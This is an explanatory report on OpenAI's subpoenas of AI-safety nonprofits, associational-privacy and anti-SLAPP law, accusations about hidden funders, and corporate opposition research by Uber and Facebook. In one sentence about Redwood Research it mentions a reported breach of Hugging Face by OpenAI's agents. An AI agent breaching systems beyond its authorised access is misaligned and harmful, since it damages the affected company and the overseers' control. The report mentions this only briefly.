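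The Ninth Circuit refused, using a two-stage test. The group must first show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, loss of members or some other chilling effect, meaning that people would give up lawful speech or association for fear of the consequences. Sworn statements from members can be enough. If the group shows this, the litigant who wants the documents must show that the information is highly relevant (a stricter standard than Rule 26's), that the request is carefully tailored, and that the information is not available elsewhere. The judge weighs the litigant's need for the documents against the harm of disclosing them.

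The ruling protected only private communications among the core group who worked out the campaign's strategy and messages, not what the campaign had sent to voters. A confidentiality order can also weaken the group's case by reducing the chilling effect.

Later in the same litigation, Proposition 8's sponsors subpoenaed groups that had campaigned against the measure, including Equality California and a campaign run by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). A trial judge ordered those groups to produce some of their communications. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeal because no court had yet held them in contempt, which is normally required before appealing such an order immediately. But it said that a core group can include people from several organisations. That matters to coalitions such as EyesOnOpenAI, whose members plan together but work for dozens of employers.

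In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, 6–3, a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The Court held that such a demand must be narrowly tailored to an important government interest. California's rule failed because the state had collected the names of thousands of charities' donors and rarely used them to begin a fraud investigation. The decision does not set a test for subpoenas in private lawsuits, but it gives nonprofits a strong argument that a general wish for transparency cannot justify collecting every donor's name.

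### What First Choice changed

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court returned to the subject in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general, had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. The lower courts dismissed First Choice's federal lawsuit, reasoning that it had not yet suffered an injury because no state court had forced it to comply.

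The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that the injury occurred when the attorney general made the demand and lasted as long as the subpoena was outstanding, according to the law firm King & Spalding's analysis, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. It did not help the state that only officials would see the names. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that donor demands chill association even without disclosure to "the general public", in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

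The decision lets a nonprofit go to federal court sooner, but, as King & Spalding pointed out, the justices did not decide whether the subpoena violated the First Amendment. They sent the case back to the appeals court.

Encode could not have used the ruling to sue OpenAI. Carolina Journal's *Locke CEO praises SCOTUS ruling upholding donor privacy* explained that First Choice relied on a federal statute that allows suits against people who violate constitutional rights "under color of state law". The statute covers an attorney general, but not ordinarily a company whose lawyers use a court's subpoena procedure. A nonprofit could still cite the decision when it opposes a company's motion to compel. Jason Kwon's argument that OpenAI's subpoenas carried no penalty is also harder to defend now that nine justices have agreed that an unenforced demand for donors' names can itself cause harm.

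### Applying the tests to three requests

The nine requests OpenAI served on Encode make a good worked example because they range from narrow to almost unlimited. The answers below are predictions.

Any judge would first consider what the lawsuit was about, which had just changed. On 29 July 2025, shortly before the subpoena to Encode, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers struck out 16 of OpenAI's 55 affirmative defences, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025). One was that Musk had "unclean hands", meaning that his own misconduct should defeat his claims. Secret payments to OpenAI's critics could have been evidence for that defence. Such orders are not always final. The judge also struck the defence that Musk had sued too late, but that defence later won OpenAI the trial. In August 2025, though, OpenAI's best argument that the records were relevant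 was based on its counterclaims, in which it called Musk's offer a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop his attacks.

A request for records of Musk's gifts to Encode would probably succeed. Secret gifts could have been relevant to the counterclaims, and the request named only one donor, who was a party to the case. Encode could fairly object under Rule 26 that OpenAI should ask Musk instead, but a litigant who suspects concealment has good reason to seek records from both the donor and the recipient. Since Encode said there were no such gifts, a sworn statement confirming this might have settled the matter. The request was weakest where it covered gifts that Musk or Encode had only considered, which would include an unsuccessful fundraising pitch.

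OpenAI's request for the names of all Encode's funders would probably fail as written. Donors with no connection to Musk had no obvious relevance to the counterclaims. Encode could also argue that donors to a small group would hesitate to give if OpenAI might learn their names. OpenAI would then have to show that the full list was highly relevant and that it had no narrower way to identify any funding from Musk.

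A case involving another of Musk's companies supports the same conclusion. X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the watchdog Media Matters in Texas over its reporting on ads that appeared beside extremist posts. X demanded donor records, and the trial judge ordered Media Matters to produce them. In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended the order because it thought the demand was probably disproportionate under Rule 26.

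thezvi, in an analysis that he labelled amateur, rejected OpenAI's request for all funders outright. That goes a little too far, because a modest rewrite might have saved it. OpenAI could have asked Encode to identify any donor who was connected to Musk or had given money on his behalf. If it had found real signs that Musk was using intermediaries, a judge might have let its outside lawyers, but not the company, see a longer list.

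The request for all communications on SB 53 is the easiest of the three to reject. A judge might not need the First Amendment to do it, because the California bill was not part of the dispute between Musk and OpenAI. A judge might allow a narrower request about Musk's involvement in Encode's work on the bill, but the rest is not relevant to the case.

The privilege would protect only some of these messages. Encode's internal strategy discussions fit *Perry* well. Its emails to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees fit less well, because most of those people did not belong to a core group planning a campaign. The limits in Rule 26 protect many of those emails better than the Constitution does.

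### Why anti-SLAPP laws rarely stop a subpoena

A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a suit that burdens someone for speaking on a public matter. California's anti-SLAPP statute lets a defendant file an early motion to strike such a suit. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least minimal legal and factual merit. If the plaintiff cannot, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees. In state court, filing the motion also halts discovery, which is often the most expensive part of a lawsuit.

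A subpoena's recipient usually cannot use this motion, because the statute applies to a "cause of action", a legal claim against someone, and a subpoena is not one. A California appeals court held this in *Tendler v. www.jewishsurvivors.blogspot.com* (2008), in which a rabbi had used subpoenas to try to identify anonymous bloggers. OpenAI's claims were against Musk, so there was no claim against Encode to strike.

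Under California law, a state judge may award legal fees if someone resisted a motion to quash a subpoena in bad faith or without substantial justification, or if the subpoena was oppressive. Fees are mandatory in some cases where a litigant from outside the state tries to unmask an online speaker and cannot show a valid claim. Neither provision would have helped OpenAI's critics much, because Rule 45 governs federal subpoenas.

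Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit apply a weaker form of the anti-SLAPP statute. Defendants can use it against state-law claims but not federal ones, and a motion that disputes the facts does not halt discovery. In *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025), the full appeals court ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge denies the motion. A critic who loses the motion may now have to go through discovery and a trial before appealing the denial.

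### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The anti-SLAPP statute is much more useful when a company sues its critic directly. In July 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on X. The company accused CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X was then separate from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but he merged the two in 2025.

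X argued mainly that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping posts, or collecting them automatically, and it sought compensation for lost advertising. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH's reports were false. The Knight First Amendment Institute, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the court that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism, according to the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

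In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH, relying partly on the anti-SLAPP statute. He wrote that the suit was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. The appeal judges seemed sceptical at the hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. As of early December 2026, more than three years after X sued, no ruling on the appeal is known.

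A company can also sue in a country where California's statute does not apply, as X did when it sued Media Matters in Ireland. A California federal judge ordered X to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long before trying to bring the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

### Critics who bring the lawsuit themselves

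A group that sues a company gives up much of the protection it would have as an outsider. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, citing past incidents and future risks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

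Two of the groups' lawyers have experience with these disputes. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Platkin first among the lawyers. His subpoena led to the *First Choice* decision, which his former office lost and his clients may end up citing. The complaint also lists Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

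A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the conduct it complains of. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms that the companies' models could cause. This theory has good support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court accepted that a group can qualify by spending staff time countering an unlawful practice, as long as that time was not spent on the lawsuit itself.

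But the theory makes the groups' own spending an issue in the case. The companies can reasonably ask for budgets, work plans, records of staff time and evidence of which projects the groups postponed. They may also have a fair claim to some funding records, because if a foundation gave a group money specifically to work on AI, the companies could argue that the group diverted nothing. Donor information that was irrelevant when OpenAI wanted it from Encode could therefore be relevant here.

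The companies' access would still have limits. The California Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Britt v. Superior Court* (1978). Homeowners had sued over noise and pollution from San Diego's airport, and the port authority that ran it demanded details of their political activity against the airport. The court held that plaintiffs give up associational privacy only for matters directly relevant to their claims. On that reasoning, the AI companies could examine the groups' accounts much more easily than their conversations with legislators. The complaint's argument about danger rests mostly on the companies' own statements and on reported incidents, so the groups' private opinions would add little.

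As parties, the groups must also answer written questions and send witnesses to be questioned under oath, and a judge can penalise them or even dismiss their claims if they refuse. In return, they can demand the companies' internal safety records. State attorneys general get that power without the same exposure, because a state has no donors to disclose. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Claims Journal reported that eight more states followed in October.

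As of early December 2026, no company is known to have demanded the four groups' records. If one does, the demand would not by itself be evidence of retaliation. It would be useful to compare what the company asks for with what the groups have to prove.

### Possible reforms

The main weakness in the present rules is that a broad demand costs a company little but can cost a small nonprofit a lot, even if the company never enforces it. AI could widen that gap. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, argued that OpenAI should show unusual restraint because it will soon have "fleets of long-horizon lawyer agents".

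One option is to extend anti-SLAPP protection to subpoenas. The District of Columbia already allows a special motion to quash when someone seeks the identity of a person who spoke on a public issue. A similar motion could cover donor lists and lobbying records. But state and local laws do little against federal subpoenas, so Congress or the federal courts' rule-makers would have to create one for those.

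Another option is to make companies pay the recipient's legal fees whenever they drop a subpoena after an objection. This would have compensated Encode's volunteer lawyers, but a company that had to pay for dropping a subpoena might go to court instead, which would be worse for the nonprofit. The rule would also punish lawyers who asked in good faith and dropped the subpoena after receiving a convincing answer. Fees make more sense when a judge finds that large parts of a demand had no plausible connection to the case.

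Any reform has to leave room for litigants who need an outsider's evidence. The oil company Chevron faced a multibillion-dollar pollution judgment in Ecuador and believed that the opposing lawyers had obtained it by fraud. It subpoenaed and obtained unused footage from a documentary film-maker who had followed those lawyers. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that there had been fraud, and the footage was part of the evidence. But when Chevron subpoenaed the environmental group Amazon Watch in the same dispute, a magistrate judge in California quashed the demand on First Amendment grounds. Blanket immunity for advocacy groups would have protected Amazon Watch, but it would also encourage litigants to hide money and messages inside friendly nonprofits.

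A more modest rule would require a company to seek such information from its opponent in the lawsuit first. A notice to preserve documents would deal with the risk that evidence disappears during the delay. If the company still needed an advocacy group's donor or lobbying records, it would have to state in writing which claim each request concerned. OpenAI could have done this for Musk's donations in a sentence or two, but it would have had great difficulty linking every email about SB 53 to a claim.

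## Accusing critics of serving a hidden funder

OpenAI wanted its critics' donor records because it suspected that a rival was funding the critics. Such an accusation usually combines three claims: that a group has not disclosed its donors, that a donor controls its positions, and that its arguments are therefore wrong. Any one of these can be true when the others are false. A group may keep its donors' names private to protect them from harassment, as the NAACP did with its members in Alabama. It may publish every name and still let one donor control its positions. And a group controlled by a company's rival may still be right about the company.

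FairSearch, a coalition of Google's competitors that included Microsoft, is an example of the last case. In 2013 it complained to the European Commission about the terms Google set for makers of Android phones. Google could truthfully say that its rivals were behind the complaint. The Commission investigated anyway and fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, and a European court upheld most of the decision in 2022.

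### The steps of the argument

To get from a donor to a bad argument, an accuser has to establish four things:

1. The donor gave the group money, and the group concealed it.
2. The donor would gain if the group got its way.
3. The group takes its positions because of the money and would otherwise say something different.
4. For that reason, its arguments are wrong or deserve less belief.

A bank record, a tax filing or an admission can prove that a hidden funder paid a critic. A critic's silence about its funding is not proof, since donor privacy is the legal default. The alleged funder's interest in the outcome is usually easy to show, but it proves little, because people with nothing else in common often want the same result. For example, Musk and a Bay Area community foundation both opposed OpenAI's restructuring but wanted very different things done with the money.

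Proving that a donor controls a group is much harder than proving that it funds the group. Good evidence would be instructions from the donor, a change of position soon after a gift, silence about the donor's own misconduct, or a grant agreement that lets the donor approve publications. Agreement between donor and group is weak evidence, because donors look for groups that already agree with them. Their money still has an effect, though, because it determines which sincere people can afford staff, lawyers and advertising.

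If a group's argument can be checked, it is a fallacy to conclude that the argument is wrong because a funder controls the group. An attorney general can read the charity statutes and decide whether a petition describes them correctly, whoever paid for the petition. Funding matters more when the audience has to take a group's word for something, such as what was said in a private conversation or found in an unpublished survey. It matters most when a group claims to speak for ordinary citizens, because its funding may be the best evidence of whether it does.

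### OpenAI's theory about Musk and Meta

OpenAI had the most reason to be suspicious of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). In February 2025 this almost unknown group sponsored a California bill that could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring, which Musk was also asking a federal court to stop. Its agent in state filings was a lawyer at a prominent political law firm, and it was too new to have filed tax documents that might have shown its income, so a legislator or journalist would reasonably have asked who was funding it.

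Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) describes a letter in which Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's lawyer and a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom, requested a meeting and the names of CANI's funders. She said she was asking because several of the group's public positions echoed "themes and language" in Musk's campaign. CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, replied through the press that Musk did not fund the group. She named two of its funders: Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024. Politico found no definite sign of a link to Musk beyond OpenAI's suggestions.

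Warren answered that the funders "included" Lessig and the Balaji family, so there may have been others, and she gave no amounts. The Balaji family had appealed to Musk to investigate the death, which they believe was murder, although the police found otherwise. This connects a CANI donor to Musk, but there is no sign that he gave the family money for the group.

OpenAI's other evidence was weaker. CANI's president, Jeffrey Gardner, taught a law school admissions test and lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI called him a "prop" whom someone was using to "hide the true identity" of an opponent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. The owners of the house, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. "Elon doesn't know anything about it," they said (San Francisco Standard, quoted in The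 Decoder).

Later in 2025, after trying to subpoena CANI, OpenAI filed a complaint against the group with California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign and lobbying laws. OpenAI accused CANI of hidden ties to Musk and of "multiple violations" of the Political Reform Act, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). Anyone can file such a complaint, and the commission can fine a violator up to $5,000 per violation. As of early December 2026, no finding or penalty against CANI is known.

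Even a finding that CANI broke the Act's disclosure rules might not have helped OpenAI's theory much. The Act requires groups to report what they spend on lobbying, and a new group can easily get its reports wrong. OpenAI would still have had to show that the undisclosed money came from Musk and that he directed how CANI used it.

OpenAI also made the accusation against critics in general. On a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, one of its representatives suggested that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked the recipients of that funding to "reveal themselves", Gizmodo reported. O'Leary said that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders. But several had answered the question about Musk directly. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI in person that it had no relationship with him. Encode denied his involvement, and its founder, Sneha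 Revanur, called doubts about its motives "false and a distraction". Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project wrote in a public statement that his answer would have been "man I wish", The Decoder reported.

Some of these groups had also criticised Musk's business, which is better evidence against the accusation than their own denials. In May 2025, three months before OpenAI subpoenaed it, The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for publishing a safety framework. A group secretly funded by Musk could have done that as cover, but this seems unlikely.

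Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, months before OpenAI was founded and ten years before the subpoenas. He also signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. So OpenAI had reason to ask the institute about him, but the gift was never hidden, since both he and the institute announced it. The institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. The institute's later work also does not appear to serve Musk or Meta. In its July 2025 comparison of AI companies' safety practices, it graded OpenAI above both xAI and Meta.

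Meta objected to the restructuring in its own name, as did some philanthropic leaders, according to Los Angeles Times coverage quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. Meta therefore had no need to hide its opposition. CANI also claimed the support of Yann LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta. Warren listed him alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI scientists who did not work for AI companies, so his endorsement looks personal.

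The critics' arguments overlapped with Musk's. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) noted that Musk was already litigating some of the legal arguments in the nonprofits' petition. But both sets of opponents were applying the same charity law to the same transaction, so some overlap was almost inevitable. OpenAI also argued in the letter that many of the petition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". That was the right kind of reply, because its truth didn't depend on who had funded the petition.

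By April 2026 OpenAI was accusing Musk himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Jason Kwon had sent a letter asking the two states' attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk. Kwon cited a New Yorker article that said Musk had hired investigators to gather damaging material on Sam Altman. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, accused Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of a coordinated effort against the company, according to a Sacramento Bee story on ArcaMax. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta said it was reviewing the letter.

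If the New Yorker's account is right, Musk was willing to work against OpenAI through other people, and OpenAI's suspicion in 2025 had some basis. But hiring investigators is very different from secretly funding charities. The lawsuit let OpenAI's lawyers demand records from both Musk and the nonprofits, and the case went to trial. As of early December 2026, no payment from Musk or Meta to Encode, The Midas Project, CANI or the San Francisco Foundation has become public. A payment remains possible, because some records may remain sealed and the court delayed OpenAI's inquiry into Musk's takeover bid. But for nearly all of the groups it accused, OpenAI has not publicly shown the funding that its theory depends on.

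### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

A broader version of the accusation does not depend on Musk. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. Sacks alleged that the campaign had about $1 billion in funding (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who tracks the funding of groups concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of those groups, rejected his account. Because Sacks was a government official, his remarks are not evidence of what any AI company believed.

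Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped found Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which advises them on their giving. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of $2.879 billion in funding for the field, about 71% of it (roughly $2 billion) from Coefficient Giving. The map is useful evidence that the money is concentrated, but much weaker evidence of how much anyone has spent on political advocacy.

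The total combines money for technical research, training courses and academic posts with money for lobbying and publicity. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a technical group that investigated a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *The Next Web* put the grant at $36 million (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A legislator who wants to know how much is spent on lobbying for a bill should not count that grant, although Redwood's findings may well influence the debate. Any such map can also count a dollar twice if one nonprofit passes it on to another, and it adds together many years of grants, so readers may mistake the total for an annual budget.

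The total also excludes what AI companies and their investors spend on politics, so it cannot show which side has more money. Nor does it account for the many critics, such as parents' groups, trade unions and local charities, who have other concerns. Even an accurate total would not show that a donor told a group what to think.

Other critics of the movement have used a far larger number. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported that a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post repeated this as spending by "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called that deceptive. The objection is fair, because the $5.9 billion is close to everything Tuna and Moskovitz have given away for all causes, and much of that went to global health. In the same report, the Bull Moose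 Project counted $611 million for candidates, political nonprofits and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

Sacks also claimed that the money had turned the public against AI. The history of the spending does not fit this claim well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and helped place people in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. They began appealing to the public on a large scale only recently. Their spending therefore explains a good deal of why so many officials and researchers worry about extreme risks, but it is a less convincing explanation for public opposition, such as parents' dislike of chatbots.

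That may change as the groups buy larger audiences. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the public has a "massive awareness gap" and increasingly gets its information from online creators. Viewers have good reason to want to know who paid for a sponsored video.

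### Why the funding deserves scrutiny anyway

A funder that supplies most of a field's money can shape the field without giving orders. Groups that hope for another grant have a reason to avoid offending it, and work that does not interest it may never begin. Outsiders such as legislators may also mistake a letter signed by ten organisations for ten independent judgements when the same foundation pays most of the signatories' salaries.

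People move between the funders and the companies too. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. None of this was secret, but a funder of the companies' critics has had close personal ties to two of the companies.

Some of the donors also have money in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* adds that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI, including on how it produces its ratings, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. It accepts that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that the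 arrangement is a problem even if they are fair. This is a better criticism than Sacks's because it identifies a specific donor and his interest, and suggests a remedy.

It also points to a different bias from the one OpenAI suspected. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were both "pretty leveraged into AI". Much of the next wave of giving also depends on the value of AI companies. Stan put this giving at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Donors in this position would lose money if their grantees succeeded in stopping AI development. A sceptic therefore has more reason to worry that groups will go easy on Anthropic, or favour rules that suit it, than that these donors are paying for attacks on the whole industry.

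The same funders have begun to pay for journalism. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement plans to spend that amount on coverage of AI. Readers should be able to see who paid for that coverage, just as they would want to know if OpenAI had paid for it.

The groups can answer the charge of secrecy where their money comes from Coefficient Giving, which publishes most of its grants. That is largely why critics can add them up. The charge is fairer against CANI, which never published a full list of its donors. The charge that funders control the movement as a whole is weak. Its members disagree about whether to pause AI development or only make it more transparent, and many held their views before any grant. The opponents of OpenAI's restructuring included more than 30 former employees, who knew the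 company from working there.

The same questions apply to the industry's side. The super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Those donors are public, but some of the spending is harder to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, accused two super PACs backed by AI investors of concealing whom they pay. It alleged that they had sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million, to two Delaware corporations that were registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). Like OpenAI's complaint about CANI, this is an unproven allegation, but it is based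 on spending records rather than a street name.

The safety side can no longer present itself as the poorer side. By October 2026 super PACs that favour AI safety rules had become a major source of campaign money, while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of these pro-safety groups, Public First, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. OpenAI was therefore right that a competitor's leader might put money behind AI safety politics. But OpenAI had not named Anthropic, the donation was public, and it went to a super PAC rather than to the small nonprofits OpenAI had accused.

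### What a fair funding question looks like

A company can reasonably ask who funds its critics. Whether the question is fair depends on how the company asks and what it does with the answer.

- **It names the suspected donor and gives its evidence.** O'Leary's letter to CANI did this, although the evidence was thin. The remark to a whole call of nonprofits that competitors were funding them did not.
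- **It asks for no more than it needs.** If the worry is Musk, a signed statement about him is enough to begin with. A group with nervous donors could let an independent accountant check its records and confirm the answer without publishing any names.
- **It treats money and control as different questions.** The group should be able to point to its grant terms, and to occasions when it criticised the donor or the donor's business.
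- **It concentrates on large gifts from people with a stake in the outcome.** A $50 donation from a student has no bearing on whether a rival is steering a campaign.
- **It comes with a reply to the group's argument.** Otherwise the audience learns something about the critic and nothing about whether the criticism is true.
- **The company withdraws the accusation if the evidence does not appear.** It should do so as publicly as it made the accusation.
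- **The company answers the same question itself.** It should name the advocacy groups, research and political committees that it pays for, with the amounts.

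## How Uber, Facebook and other technology companies investigated their critics

Looking up who funds a critic is one kind of opposition research, the gathering of damaging information about a political opponent. Political campaigns routinely research rival candidates, and companies research journalists, plaintiffs and advocacy groups. Much of this research is harmless. A company that reads a group's tax filings, court records and old statements may find a real conflict of interest, and anyone who doubts the finding can check the same documents.

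Opposition research is much harder to defend when researchers lie to get information, since people might have refused to talk if they had known who was asking. Inquiries into a critic's family, health or debts are also hard to defend, because these rarely affect whether the criticism is right. Even accurate material can mislead the public if a company gets it published through people who appear independent.

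Technology companies did all of this well before the fights over AI bills. The older cases are useful because court orders and leaks made many internal emails public. One of the companies, Facebook, is now Meta, a frontier AI company.

### Emil Michael's remarks about journalists

At a private dinner in November 2014, Emil Michael, a senior vice president at Uber, suggested that the company fight back against the press by spending "a million dollars" on opposition researchers to look into journalists' personal lives and families, according to CNN (2014). He singled out Sarah Lacy, the editor of the technology site PandoDaily, who had recently accused Uber of "sexism and misogyny" (Fox Business' *Uber Responds to BuzzFeed Report on Journalism Smear Campaign*).

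Ben Smith, BuzzFeed's editor-in-chief, was one of the guests and published the remarks. Michael had thought the dinner was off the record, but Smith said nobody from Uber had told him so. The Washington Examiner's *Uber Executive Suggests Digging Up Dirt On Journalists* (2014) reported that Michael said in a statement through Uber that he regretted the remarks and that they did not reflect his views or the company's.

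There is no sign that Uber hired such a team, so the episode is evidence of one executive's attitude rather than of a company programme. Michael kept his job until 2017. In May 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, a post that covers AI.

### Meyer v. Kalanick

A year after the dinner, Uber did hire investigators. On 16 December 2015 Spencer Meyer, a conservationist associated with Yale, filed an antitrust suit against Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Uber's general counsel immediately asked the chief security officer, "Could we find out a little more about this plaintiff?" The security officer passed the job to the director of investigations, telling him to use anyone who could do it "well and under the radar". The director hired Ergo, a New York firm with a former CIA official among its managing partners, and asked the firm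 to describe the work vaguely enough to keep it "discreet from a discovery perspective". Judge Rakoff set out these exchanges in his opinion in *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016).

Ergo's investigator contacted 28 acquaintances and colleagues of Meyer and his lawyer, Andrew Schmidt. He told Meyer's contacts that he was profiling promising conservation researchers, and told one of Schmidt's contacts that he was profiling promising labour lawyers. He approached Meyer's landlord claiming to be researching the property market. He secretly recorded eight phone interviews, although some of the people interviewed had phone numbers from states where that is illegal. In one call he asked whether Meyer had personal problems that might affect his reputation, or had ever been in trouble with the law.

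Ergo's report on Meyer was nearly all positive or neutral, but it advised Uber that he might be "particularly sensitive" to publicity that damaged his professional reputation.

Meyer's lawyers heard about the calls and asked Kalanick's outside lawyer, who replied, "Whoever is behind these calls, it is not us." A month later, after Meyer's side prepared to seek a subpoena against Ergo, he admitted that Uber had hired the firm. The judge concluded that he had not lied and that Uber's in-house lawyers had given him false information. The judge considered them negligent, perhaps grossly so, but did not find that they had misled him deliberately.

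Uber said it had wanted to know whether Meyer was a safety threat to Kalanick or its staff. Rakoff was "profoundly skeptical" because nothing in the documents mentioned safety. He thought Uber had more likely been looking for derogatory personal information it could use to intimidate Meyer and Schmidt or to prejudice the court against them.

The judge found that Ergo's conduct was fraudulent and arguably criminal. The firm did not have the licence that New York requires of private investigators. He therefore refused to let Uber and Ergo keep Ergo's files confidential as lawyers' work product. In July 2016 he barred Uber and Kalanick from using Ergo's findings in the case. He also barred them and Ergo from using deception or other unlawful means to investigate anyone involved in it. Uber and Kalanick accepted the order without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay an undisclosed sum towards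 Meyer's legal costs. Because of that agreement, the judge did not have to decide whether Uber's lawyers had failed in their duty to supervise the investigators.

The order still allowed Uber to research Meyer without deception on matters relevant to the case, such as whether he was suitable to represent other customers in a class action. Ergo had defended itself by citing earlier cases in which courts allowed investigators to pose as customers, for example to check whether a business was obeying a court order. Those investigators were testing the opponent's conduct, whereas Ergo was collecting gossip about a man because he had sued. The judge added that he would reject any broader rule that let litigants lie to gain an advantage.

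### Facebook, Definers and George Soros

Facebook's best-known investigation of a critic involved the investor and philanthropist George Soros. In 2017 the company hired Definers, a Washington public relations firm with Republican ties. After Soros called Facebook a "menace to society" in January 2018, Definers looked into whether he had a financial motive, relying largely on public information. This account comes from *Elliot Schrage on Definers* (2018), a memo by Facebook's departing head of communications and policy.

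Definers then turned to Freedom from Facebook, a coalition that wanted regulators to break up Facebook. The firm learned that Soros was funding several of the coalition's member groups and gave reporters documents about the funding. Facebook wanted to show that the coalition was not the spontaneous grassroots campaign it claimed to be.

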